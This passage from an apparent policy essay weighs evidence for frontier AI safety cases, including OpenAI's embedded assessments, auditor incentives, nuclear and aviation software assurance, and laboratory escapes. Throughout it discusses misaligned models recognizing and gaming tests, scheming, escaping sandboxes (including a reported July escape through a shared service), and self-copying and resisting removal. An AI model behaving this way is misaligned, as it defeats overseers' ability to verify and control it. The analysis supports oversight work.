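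Safety culture is even harder to judge from outside. Shortly before its agreements with outside evaluators in November, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases program, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company said that they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. The three believe they were actually fired for their safety advocacy.

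Outsiders can't tell which account is right. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. That could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because staff who are unsure what could get them dismissed may not raise concerns they are allowed to raise. The resulting drop in internal complaints would look like an improvement in safety.

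David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he left, has also criticized the company's culture. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he thinks it moves from one launch to the next without taking the necessary care. His view matters because outsiders rely on the reports he worked on, but he is one former employee, and others may have seen it differently.

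### Evaluators inside the company

The case for independent checks is that a developer has strong reasons to judge its own evidence generously, while an outside evaluator has no product to launch. If that evaluator works inside the company, it can also check whether staff follow the written rules, which neither a published policy nor a test of the finished model would reveal.

Amodei proposed in September that AI companies embed evaluators of this kind. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, quotes his call for "employee-like access" for teams that can "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out its agreements with four organizations:

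| Assessor | What it examines | A main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | It needs OpenAI's involvement to talk at length with employees who are not on an approved list |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
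| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

All four assessments could produce useful evidence about models, tests or monitors. But Mowshowitz points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and such checks were the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. A safety case that rests on the organization needs that check more than any other. For example, nobody in the program is assigned to find out whether the head of safety's veto works.

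The assessors also have much less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She values conversations with employees because evaluators learn from them what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people not on the list.

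The terms contain some protections. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report which requests for access OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce will also give its full findings, including those about internal models, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. However, the public will learn nothing from Transluce about models at the internal stage, when OpenAI relies most on its own organization.

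Time also limits outside checks. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack only two days on site, then extended this to six. The three investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results often missed key details or were wrong. If auditors come to depend on AI models to read the records of other AI models, their audits may share the blind spots of the models they are auditing.

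Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change a company's behavior by themselves. She wants measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix the problems evaluators find, and clear rules on who is responsible for what.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Some proposals would make outside auditing a licensed profession. Under a scheme promoted by Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, the government would set safety standards and license private auditors to certify that developers meet them. Developers would join voluntarily and receive partial protection from lawsuits in return. An auditor that failed to secure the required outcomes could lose its license.

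Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks auditors in such a market would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and cost. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If an employee of one agency thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. The government had certified these agencies too. But any penalty would come about a decade later and was never large enough to threaten them, whereas being strict would have lost them business immediately.

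This incentive to be lenient can be strong. Suppose an auditor would lose a $5 million contract by failing a client, and expects only a 1 in 100 chance that passing it will ever lead to a fine. The fine would have to be at least $500 million for leniency to stop being profitable. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000. The calculation leaves out conscience and reputation, and reputation can matter a great deal, as it did when clients abandoned Enron's accountants, Arthur Andersen. But governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left.

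Customers may not demand strict audits either. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire inspection because their own property could burn. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who never bought it, so its customers may prefer the auditor that causes the least delay.

One reply is that Scholl's objection applies to auditors whom the developer chooses and pays, and that the developer need not do either. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for their pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Asma Shora, a visiting fellow at a Cambridge research center, argues in the Hindustan Times for significant government investment and for audits with continuous access that a company cannot withdraw. A regulator could also collect a fee from every developer and assign auditors at random. Scholl answers that random assignment would remove the competition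 that is supposed to make auditors invent better tests. But governments and foundations can fund research on testing directly, so the loss of competition seems worth accepting.

Refusing payment removes only part of the problem. OpenAI still chose its assessors, and it approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce hopes to do a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the two have yet to settle the details. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, even if it takes no money. Publishing the refused requests helps because it leaves the evaluator less room to go easy on the company in private. For a safety case, though, the developer should not be able to decide whether the auditor comes back.

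### What an auditor cannot learn

The rating agencies could at least have read every loan, as a reader commented below Scholl's article. Even a fully independent auditor with unlimited access could read all of an AI developer's files and still not learn whether the model is aligned, because the developer does not know either.

For example, OpenAI's tests of the long-task model it withdrew in July had missed important failures. An auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI ran those tests properly and reported them honestly, and might have noticed that they did not cover long tasks well. But the auditor would have had to design new tests to discover what the model would do.

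An audit is worth more when the developer's tests are good. Take again the observer who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is misaligned, and a set of tests that an aligned model always passes and a misaligned one passes half the time. Suppose the observer also suspects, with a probability of 1 in 5, that the developer would report a pass whatever the result. A misaligned model then leads to a reported pass with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of misalignment after the report is

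(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8) ≈ 0.13

An audit that confirms the test result removes suspicion about it and lowers the chance that the model is misaligned from 13 to 11 percent. But if a misaligned model can recognize most tests and so passes 90 percent of the time, the same audit lowers that chance only from 18.7 to 18.4 percent.

Outsiders can do better than this by running their own tests. METR will set its own priorities within the run it examines, and Transluce may use some of its own tools. They may find failures that OpenAI didn't think to look for, and one such discovery could justify the whole program. But if they find nothing, they will be as unsure as OpenAI whether the model recognized their tests, and whether anyone can yet interpret its internals well enough to tell.

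## Software that could not be tested to the reliability required: nuclear and aviation practice

When computers began to protect reactors and fly aircraft, regulators also had to rule on software that nobody could test thoroughly enough. They therefore considered how carefully the manufacturer had developed it. Their approach is the closest precedent for using process evidence in a safety case about AI.

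### The British two-part rule

In Britain, a company that runs a nuclear plant has to make the case that the plant is safe, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses that case. Computer systems that shut down a reactor in an emergency are usually too complex for the standard methods of estimating reliability. In its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), ONR instead expects an argument with two "legs".

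One leg, "production excellence", concerns how the manufacturer made the system. The company must show that the manufacturer followed accepted standards from the first specification to the installed system, used a modern quality management system, and tested every function. People who took no part in specifying or designing the system must check it against its specification.

The other leg is "independent confidence-building", in which a team independent of the suppliers examines the finished product. ONR prefers the team to use different methods from the manufacturer's. The team may use static analysis, which looks for faults in the code without running it, or run thousands of random tests that match the demands the plant would make. It also checks the manufacturer's design process and test program. An earlier edition of ONR's guidance, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), recommended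 that examiners from outside the plant's purchasing group have financial autonomy and a route to the company's main board.

The company must carry out compensating activities aimed at any weaknesses in the production process. Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK*, explains how ONR applies this to devices that plants buy off the shelf. Other evidence may be enough to cover a minor gap, if the company can justify this. A more significant gap requires a compensating activity, which the manufacturer sometimes has to carry out. For example, if nobody had reviewed one part of the code, a thorough review of that part could compensate, but a certificate praising the manufacturer's safety culture could not, because the code would still be unreviewed.

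Activities that compensate for a weakness in production do not count as independent confidence-building. If the company uses static analysis for this purpose, the independent team has to do something suitably different, such as analyzing the code with another tool.

The independent examination can also undermine the evidence of production excellence. If the team finds a significant number of faults, the company has to correct them, search the production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent examination on the corrected system. ONR accepts that a stronger case on one leg may reduce what it requires on the other, "but both legs need to be sound".

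Nuclear regulators in other countries take a similar view. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2015), which sets out a position shared by experts from seven countries, requires evidence about the development process, the product and the competence of the staff. Evidence about people and procedures is therefore a formal part of the safety case, but it can't replace evidence about the product.

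### A limit on the claim, and a different backup

ONR expresses a protection system's reliability as the probability that it fails when needed. Without a strong justification, a company may claim a probability no lower than about 3 in 10 for a computer-based system. If both legs of the justification are sound, it can claim a much lower one, but ONR considers 1 in 10,000 the best that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques.

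Testing can demonstrate reliability up to this limit. ONR calculates that about 46,000 suitable tests without a failure would do so with 99 percent confidence. British regulators thus dealt with the limits of testing partly by restricting how much a plant may rely on its software.

Some plants need more protection than this. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on England's east coast, the reactor protection system was allowed to fail only about once in 10 million demands. The designers divided this requirement between a computerized primary system and a secondary system:

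1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

The justification for multiplying the two figures relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. ONR still considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems fail independently. Where a plant needs better than 1 in 10,000, it therefore expects a simple hardware backup, although it may accept two different computer systems after a special review.

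*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a study for the British government's nuclear safety advisers, explains that simple hardware is desirable because only an extremely simple system can plausibly be called free of some kinds of design fault.

ONR also warns its inspectors about companies that combine many small claims. If three minor control systems each fail 1 time in 10, multiplying those rates would give a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three fail together. But ONR will credit the three together with no better than about 1 in 10 unless the company puts them through the full two-part procedure.

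### How much a second argument adds

The two-part rule makes sense only if two arguments justify more confidence than one. Bloomfield and Littlewood addressed this question in *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003) and again in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004).

In their example, a protection system passes 4,603 tests without a failure. If the tests represent real use, this leaves at most a 1 percent doubt that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. But perhaps the tests do not represent real use. As in the formula of Ord and colleagues, the observer has to allow for the chance that the argument's assumptions are false. If that chance is 1 percent, and the observer cautiously treats the claim as false in that case, the total doubt is

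0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 ≈ 0.02

or twice the doubt that the test results alone suggest. More tests would not remove the doubt about the assumptions, but a second argument that relies on different assumptions can reduce it.

If two arguments were independent and each justified 90 percent confidence, together they would justify 99 percent. Bloomfield and Littlewood think that real arguments are unlikely to be that independent. They cite the example of physicists around the world who measured constants such as the speed of light for more than a century, checking one another's work, and still overestimated the accuracy of their results.

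Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modeled a safety case that combines tests with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. In a reasonably plausible example, adding the second argument reduced the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level. That is useful, but less than the reduction to a tenth that independence would have given in the 90 percent example. If a developer had lowered to 3 percent the chance that its model is scheming, and each further argument cut that chance to a third, it would need eight more arguments to get below 1 in 100,000.

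Littlewood and Wright also found that a second argument can lower confidence even when its evidence is entirely favorable. This could happen with, for example, 1,000 programs, half of them safe. For 900, the specification is correct. For the other 100, it is so loose that any program would satisfy it. Testers judge results against the specification, so all 100 programs with a loose specification pass. Among the other 900, all 450 safe programs pass, along with 5 unsafe ones.

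Engineers then try to prove that each program meets its specification. They always succeed if the specification is loose. Proving that a program meets a correct specification is difficult, so they succeed for only 135 of the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones.

| Evidence | Safe programs | Unsafe programs | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 500 | 55 | 10 percent |
| Passed the tests and the proof | 185 | 50 | 21 percent |

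A program that passes both the tests and the proof is more likely to be unsafe than one known only to have passed the tests, because a successful proof is partly a sign that the specification is loose, and a loose specification also makes the test results worthless. Littlewood and Wright do not say whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

### Matching the process to the severity of failure

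Aircraft software faces a much stricter requirement than reactor software. Littlewood and colleagues explain how aviation authorities arrived at it. Commercial aircraft had about one accident per million flying hours. The authorities decided that system failures should account for no more than a tenth of that rate, and an aircraft has roughly 100 critical systems. The limit for each system is therefore

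1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

per flying hour, which is far beyond what tests can confirm. An aircraft also has no equivalent of shutting down the reactor, because it is in a safe state only when it is stationary on the ground.

DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard, assigns software to a level according to the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is for software whose failure could cause the loss of the aircraft, and Level E is for software whose failure would not affect safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. The standard does not require them to demonstrate a failure rate for their code.

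The tests also become more demanding. At Level C, they must run every statement in the program at least once. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If an alarm should sound only when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, testers must show that changing either condition alone silences it.

Even aviation combines process evidence with evidence about the product itself. About 60 percent of DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, concerned the process, and the rest related more directly to the product. Boeing also tested the 777's flight controls with extensive simulations and many test flights, which Littlewood and colleagues considered a significant source of confidence.

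John McDermid objected to this kind of standard in the early 2000s, arguing that no evidence connects following a particular process with achieving a particular failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues had earlier found no independent evidence, apart from practitioners' experience, that DO-178B's objectives were either necessary or sufficient to produce airworthy software. In his more recent work on AI safety, McDermid also insists on assessing the model.

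Such evidence would be hard to collect, because failures this rare take too long to observe. Aviation's good safety record, which supporters of the standard can cite, suggests that the whole system of design, testing, training and maintenance works, but it doesn't show how much the software process contributes.

Littlewood and colleagues were also skeptical of evidence about the organization. They thought methods of rating a software developer's capability were too immature to predict whether its critical software would be highly reliable. They wrote that quality assurance "will not compensate for poor design", and that direct evidence is usually better than indirect evidence. The same caution applies to AI developers' governance and safety culture, which are indirect evidence about their models.

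### The Boeing 737 MAX

A process that matches rigor to severity works only if someone judges the severity correctly. Boeing misjudged it for MCAS, a function of the 737 MAX that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings caused it to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

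Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. In 2020, investigators for the US House of Representatives reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic.

The software met its specification. The main faults were in the specification and in the assumptions about pilots, so checking the code more rigorously against the specification would not have revealed them. Littlewood and colleagues had warned in 1998 that errors in the requirements generally have the most serious consequences.

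The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing. This was already normal when Boeing developed the 777 in the 1990s. The FAA lacked the staff to check everything in detail, so it appointed engineers to check on its behalf, many of whom worked for the manufacturers.

Littlewood and colleagues judged this arrangement favorably. The engineers understood the project better than an outsider could, and although they might have divided loyalties, the FAA approved each of them individually and they reported directly to it. By the time of the 737 MAX, the FAA had delegated the work to a unit inside Boeing, whose members reported to company managers. This change removed a protection that Littlewood and colleagues had considered very important in 1998. Reporting lines matter just as much for evaluators who work inside AI companies.

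### Applying the rule to an AI model and its barriers

The British rule depends on the independent team having something to check the product against. A reactor protection system's specification might require it to shut the reactor down if the temperature passes a certain limit, and examiners can trace that requirement to particular lines of code. Nobody has written a complete specification of aligned behavior, and nobody can yet read a model's weights the way engineers read code.

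An AI developer can therefore offer only part of the independent leg. The production leg is also weaker, because there is no accepted process for making an aligned model. The British rule requires both legs to be sound, so more evidence about the developer's organization could not make up for a missing examination of the model.

Reactor software also does not act strategically. A faulty program fails whenever it receives the inputs that trigger the fault, whether or not anyone is testing it, so random tests can reveal how often it fails. A misaligned model, however, may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested.

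A perfect test record could even count against such a model, much as the successful proof counted against the programs. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is misaligned. An aligned model would get a perfect score only 30 percent of the time, because it makes innocent mistakes, while a misaligned model would recognize the tests and always get a perfect score. After a perfect score, the chance of misalignment is

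0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.45

or 45 percent. This assumes that the misaligned model is better at the tests than the aligned one, which need not be true. But it shows why evaluators should ask how a misaligned model would have scored before they treat a good result as reassuring.

The difficulty of combining uncertain claims carries over to AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, in which every claim had to be true. It concluded that high confidence would probably be very hard to reach, especially where experts have to judge uncertain future outcomes. If a case needs ten independent claims and each deserves 95 percent confidence, confidence in the whole case is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The paper suggests that several different arguments for the same claim might help. *Quantifying Confidence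 in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) has since proposed a systematic way to calculate confidence in a safety case, though the result still depends on the judgments used to calculate it.

The British rule is easier to apply to the barriers around a model, because many of them are ordinary software with a clear purpose. Engineers can specify that a sandbox must block every outside connection, or that a research job must get no output once it loses permission. A developer could show how it built these controls, have an independent team examine them, and compensate for specific weaknesses.

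ONR's limits would still be demanding. If a misaligned model tried to get past a software barrier just once, a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure would be ten times the threshold of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues proposed. Adding a simple hardware backup, such as a physical switch that cuts the network connection, could meet the threshold if the backup failed no more than 1 time in 10 and independently of the software. But ONR's figures assume that the barriers are responding to faults in the plant, not to a model searching for weaknesses, so the developer would also need evidence from deliberate attacks on both barriers.

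## Hazards held by institutions: reactors and high-containment laboratories

Reactor fuel is dangerous even when all the software works, and nobody can make it harmless and still generate power from it. A live virus in a research laboratory is similar. Engineers and institutions keep these hazards behind barriers, as an AI developer relying on containment would do with a model it assumed was misaligned.

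### When regulators could no longer count on the containment building

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated American nuclear power before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) existed, treated the containment building as the last independent barrier. It expected the building to hold the radioactive material even if a reactor's core melted.

The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that a 1957 study estimated up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage if a reactor building failed. Experts put the probability at around 1 in a million per reactor per year, but the Atomic Energy Commission admitted that nobody knew the exact figure.

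An unpublished update in 1965 raised the damage estimate to $17 billion. According to an NRC history of the period, a contractor also tried to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from 1,500 reactor-years of operation. The contractor was 95 percent confident that one would occur no more than once in 500 reactor-years, which is the bound the 3/n rule gives for 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe. Experts thought the true probability might be as low as 1 in a billion per reactor-year, 2 million times lower than the data could support.

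The probability of a release is

P(release) = P(core melts) × P(containment fails | core melts)

Suppose a reactor core melts once in 10,000 years and the containment building fails in 1 melt out of 100. A release then occurs once in a million years. But if a melting core always breaks the building, a release occurs once in 10,000 years, and the building does not make releases any rarer.

In November 1965, reactor experts still assumed that the two failures were independent, according to a review published by the American Nuclear Society. By June 1966 they were asking what a large mass of molten fuel would do to the containment building. New reactors were much larger and so produced more decay heat, the heat that fuel gives off after a reactor shuts down, but manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might burn through the concrete floor or cause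 an explosion that broke the walls.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised the problem that summer while reviewing two proposed plants, Dresden III in Illinois and Indian Point II in New York. General Electric, which would build the Dresden reactor, had no technical solution for a melted core. Westinghouse proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" under the Indian Point reactor but did not claim it was proven. The committee approved both plants after the companies improved the emergency cooling, which was supposed to keep the core from melting.

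The committee also drafted a letter urging work on reactors that could withstand a meltdown if the cooling failed. The AEC's commissioners feared that the public would misunderstand the letter and asked the committee to withhold it while a task force studied the problem. In October 1967 the task force publicly acknowledged that a melted core might breach the containment building.

Public safety now depended mainly on emergency cooling, which engineers had hardly tested. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho heated a simulated core nine inches long, let its cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. According to a shorter NRC history, steam pressure kept the coolant away from the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break. The results surprised the researchers and cast doubt on the methods they used to predict accidents. The tests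 did not show that real systems would fail, because a real core was 12 feet long and the model differed from a reactor in other ways.

The AEC had relied on one unproven barrier to compensate for another, and it had kept approving plants for about four years before the tests exposed the problem. In June 1971 it responded with rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate, which would force some plants to run at lower power. The limit resembles a capability ceiling for AI because both reduce the demand on a barrier that nobody can show to be strong enough.

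A General Electric vice-president had meanwhile asked for compensation in the other direction, suggesting that better emergency cooling might allow "compensating adjustments" in the equipment that limits the consequences of an accident. Clifford Beck, a senior AEC regulator, disagreed. He said plants needed both kinds of protection until the probability of a major accident was negligible. His reasoning would also apply to an AI developer that asked to do less work on alignment because it had improved its sandbox.

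### Equipment before procedures

The NRC has since issued guidance on how far a plant may rely on its staff to make up for its equipment. *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (Regulatory Guide 1.174, 2018) lists seven aspects of defense in depth for plant owners to consider when they want to change something their license covers. The second is to preserve "adequate capability of design features without an overreliance on programmatic activities as compensatory measures".

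Programmatic activities are the work staff do under standing programs, such as inspection, maintenance, training and quality assurance. The NRC does not forbid reactor owners from using them as compensation. For example, a reactor has only one pressure vessel, and regular inspections give some assurance that it will not fail.

The NRC warns that reliance on a program may be excessive when the program replaces an engineered way of performing a safety function, or when a failure of the program could stop an engineered safety feature from working.

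The NRC guide doesn't argue at length for its preference for engineered systems, but other parts of it suggest reasons. Defense in depth is partly meant to cover failures that nobody has foreseen, while people usually write procedures for situations they expect. NRC also tells owners to guard against human error, and more manual tasks create more opportunities for it. An automatic pump might fail to start 1 time in 1,000. If the owner replaces it with a pump that an operator has to start, and the operator forgets 1 time in 100, failure becomes ten times as likely.

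OpenAI's July incident fits NRC's second situation, because its monitors could not help while staff had left them off. Automatically blocking any run whose monitors were off would have removed the dependence on staff to turn them on. By NRC's standard, vetoes, safety reviews and incident plans can support a sandbox, but a developer that used them instead of a sandbox would be relying on them too much.

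The guide does allow an owner to rely on procedures temporarily while repairing equipment, if the repair time is reasonable given how serious the fault is. An AI developer could use the same argument while it repairs a sandbox. The argument is much weaker for unverified alignment, because nobody knows how long it will take to obtain the missing evidence.

The NRC's guide covers how to compare a proposed change with a plant design that regulators have already approved. The guide supports a preference for engineered barriers, but AI developers have no approved design to start from, so they cannot use it to determine how many barriers they need.

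### How much compensation is enough

In its 1999 letter, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained that people were using "arbitrary appeals to defense in depth" to resist changes that risk calculations supported. It wanted a justification, with numbers where possible, that each added protection was necessary and that the protections together were sufficient.

The committee was willing to require barriers against hazards that the calculations left out. For instance, analysts could estimate how often fires would damage a plant's cables, but their models did not cover the possible effects of smoke on sensitive equipment, so the committee thought regulators might demand barriers against smoke. A ban on live internet connections during AI training has a similar rationale, since nobody can calculate what a model might do with such a connection.

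A year later, the Advisory Committee on Nuclear Waste and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised in *Use of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informing NMSS Activities* (2000) that the number and extent of compensating measures should depend on how large the risk is and how uncertain the estimates are. Medical and industrial uses of radioactive material need few such measures, because records of past accidents show what the risks are. Reactors need more, because analysts always have to ask "what if we are wrong?"

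But the committees did not think engineers alone could decide how good each measure should be. They called this largely a value judgment and therefore a matter of policy. They cited a division that the NRC already used when it judged changes to reactors:

1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

The limit on large, early releases of radioactive material is the yearly frequency of core damage multiplied by the probability that containment then fails. Wasil and colleagues proposed the same number as a threshold for AI, but without a time period.

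In this division, containment reduces the risk only tenfold, and the plant has to achieve the rest by preventing core damage. An AI developer that divided its safety case the same way would have to show that the chance of misalignment was below 1 in 10,000, which is far beyond what current tests can support. A developer that offers no evidence of alignment is relying on its barriers alone to reduce the risk 100,000-fold.

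Regulators could rely more on barriers for protection in the case of AI. Under the committees' advice, the developer would still have to estimate how much each barrier contributes and how uncertain that estimate is.

### SARS from a laboratory in Beijing

High-containment laboratories depend on both equipment and procedures. The National Institute of Virology in Beijing kept the live virus that causes SARS, a severe lung disease, in a laboratory at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level. In the spring of 2004, two of the institute's researchers caught SARS. Neither had entered the level 3 laboratory that year, according to Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*.

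The most likely cause of the SARS outbreak was virus that the institute believed it had killed. Staff treated it with chemicals in the level 3 laboratory and then used it for experiments in an ordinary one. Nobody had evaluated whether the treatment worked or checked each batch. The World Health Organization (WHO) could not fully exclude other explanations, as Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* (2004) reports.

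One of the researchers, a graduate student, fell ill on March 25. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse. The nurse infected three of her own relatives and two patients who shared her hospital room. Her doctors first suspected an ordinary lung infection and then tuberculosis, so officials did not learn of the outbreak until about four weeks after the student fell ill. They then quarantined 747 people in Beijing and 115 in Anhui province, and the outbreak soon ended.

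Two other workers from the same laboratory had already fallen ill in early February, and investigators later found SARS antibodies in their blood. If the institute had tested them at the time, it might have found the problem about seven weeks before the student became ill. Liang and colleagues count 11 cases, including these two.

If investigators identified the cause correctly, staff carried the virus out of the level 3 laboratory because they believed the treatment had made it harmless. The institute removed a barrier because it relied on a property it had not verified. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it gave a model internet access because it assumed that training had aligned the model.

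WHO recommended that laboratories rigorously test their methods of killing the virus and handle even treated virus only at biosafety level 2 or above. These recommendations combine evidence about the hazard with a barrier in case that evidence is wrong.

### Foot-and-mouth disease from Pirbright

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on a farm in southern England, a few miles from the Pirbright research site, where a public research institute and a commercial vaccine maker both worked with the virus. Investigators from Britain's Health and Safety Executive concluded that the virus had probably leaked from the site's old drains and that vehicles had probably carried contaminated soil off the site.

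The drains carried wastewater from an initial chemical treatment to a final one. The first treatment did not reliably kill all the virus, so the drains were part of the containment. But the organizations on the site had not maintained the drains to containment standards or settled who would pay for repairs.

The outbreak reached eight livestock sites. Officials stopped it by killing infected animals and restricting the movement of others, at great cost to farmers.

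Pirbright had laboratories designed for dangerous viruses, as well as licenses and government inspections. Its weak point was shared infrastructure that was nobody's main responsibility. OpenAI's July escape similarly began in an internal service that its sandboxes shared. An auditor might therefore learn more by tracing everything that enters and leaves a sandbox than by reviewing the policies of the team that runs it.

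### How often pathogens escape

These cases show how escapes happen, but estimating how often they happen also requires knowing how many laboratories operated without an accident. Before the Beijing outbreak, one laboratory worker had caught SARS in Singapore in September 2003 and another in Taiwan that December. Neither worker infected anyone else, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News*.

Counting Beijing, that makes three incidents in roughly nine months after the 2003 epidemic ended. If 100 laboratories were working with the virus, the rate was

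3 / (100 × 0.75) = 0.04

or 4 percent per laboratory per year. With 500 laboratories, it would be 0.8 percent. Thirteen institutions in Beijing alone held SARS specimens, but a worldwide total is harder to establish, and some infections may have gone unnoticed.

In one of the best-known estimates, published in 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby counted four infections in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years of high-containment work in the United States. The infection rate was therefore at least 0.2 percent per laboratory per year, or about 1 in 500. Because there were only four infections, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200, and it does not account for unreported cases.

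Most infected workers do not start an outbreak. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate that laboratories working with flu strains that could spread easily between people have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a pandemic. Even the lower figure is ten times the threshold proposed for AI.

Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who does such work, replied that they had ignored the special precautions in laboratories like his. He calculated that, with these precautions, an infection would spread beyond his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

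Ord and colleagues' formula shows why that figure is hard to rely on. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that his calculation is seriously wrong, and that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate is right in that case. The yearly risk from this possibility alone is

0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001

or once in 10 million years, more than 3,000 times what he calculated. Specific precautions are still a good reason to expect a laboratory to do better than average, but they can't justify a number that leaves almost no room for an error in the argument.

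### What is different about AI

Reactor regulators and virologists knew roughly how much harm their hazards could do. A reactor contains a limited amount of radioactive material, and SARS had already caused 2,521 probable cases and 193 deaths in Beijing in 2003. The estimates were rough (the AEC revised one from $7 billion to $17 billion), but they helped officials decide how far from a city to build a reactor, or whom to quarantine after an exposure, and nobody has a comparable estimate for a model whose abilities are still unknown.

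A misaligned model might also look for a way out, unlike molten fuel or a virus. A leaking drain at Pirbright might release no live virus for years, until contaminated water, wet ground and passing vehicles happened to coincide. Laboratory escape rates may therefore underestimate how often a similar barrier would fail against a capable model.

Most laboratory failures have been repairable. Officials ended the Beijing outbreak within weeks of discovering it, and farmers could restock after Pirbright. But reactor accidents can contaminate land for decades, and a laboratory pandemic might be impossible to contain, so the difference from AI is one of degree. An AI system that had copied itself widely could be closer to such a pandemic than to the Beijing outbreak, and it might also resist removal.

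Another difference favors AI developers. A reactor still produces decay heat after it shuts down, which is why the AEC had to worry about emergency cooling. A model does nothing while no computer is running it, so halting the computation ends the danger immediately if the developer controls every copy and the model has left no other programs running.

AI developers can also test their barriers much more realistically than reactor researchers could. The AEC had hoped to have a reactor for accident tests ready by 1965, but it was delayed, and researchers were still using a nine-inch core in 1971. An AI developer can have the actual model attack the actual sandbox thousands of times, restore everything afterwards and examine a record of each attempt. These tests become less informative when the next model is much more capable, just as experience with small reactors was little help in predicting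 whether containment would hold in large ones.

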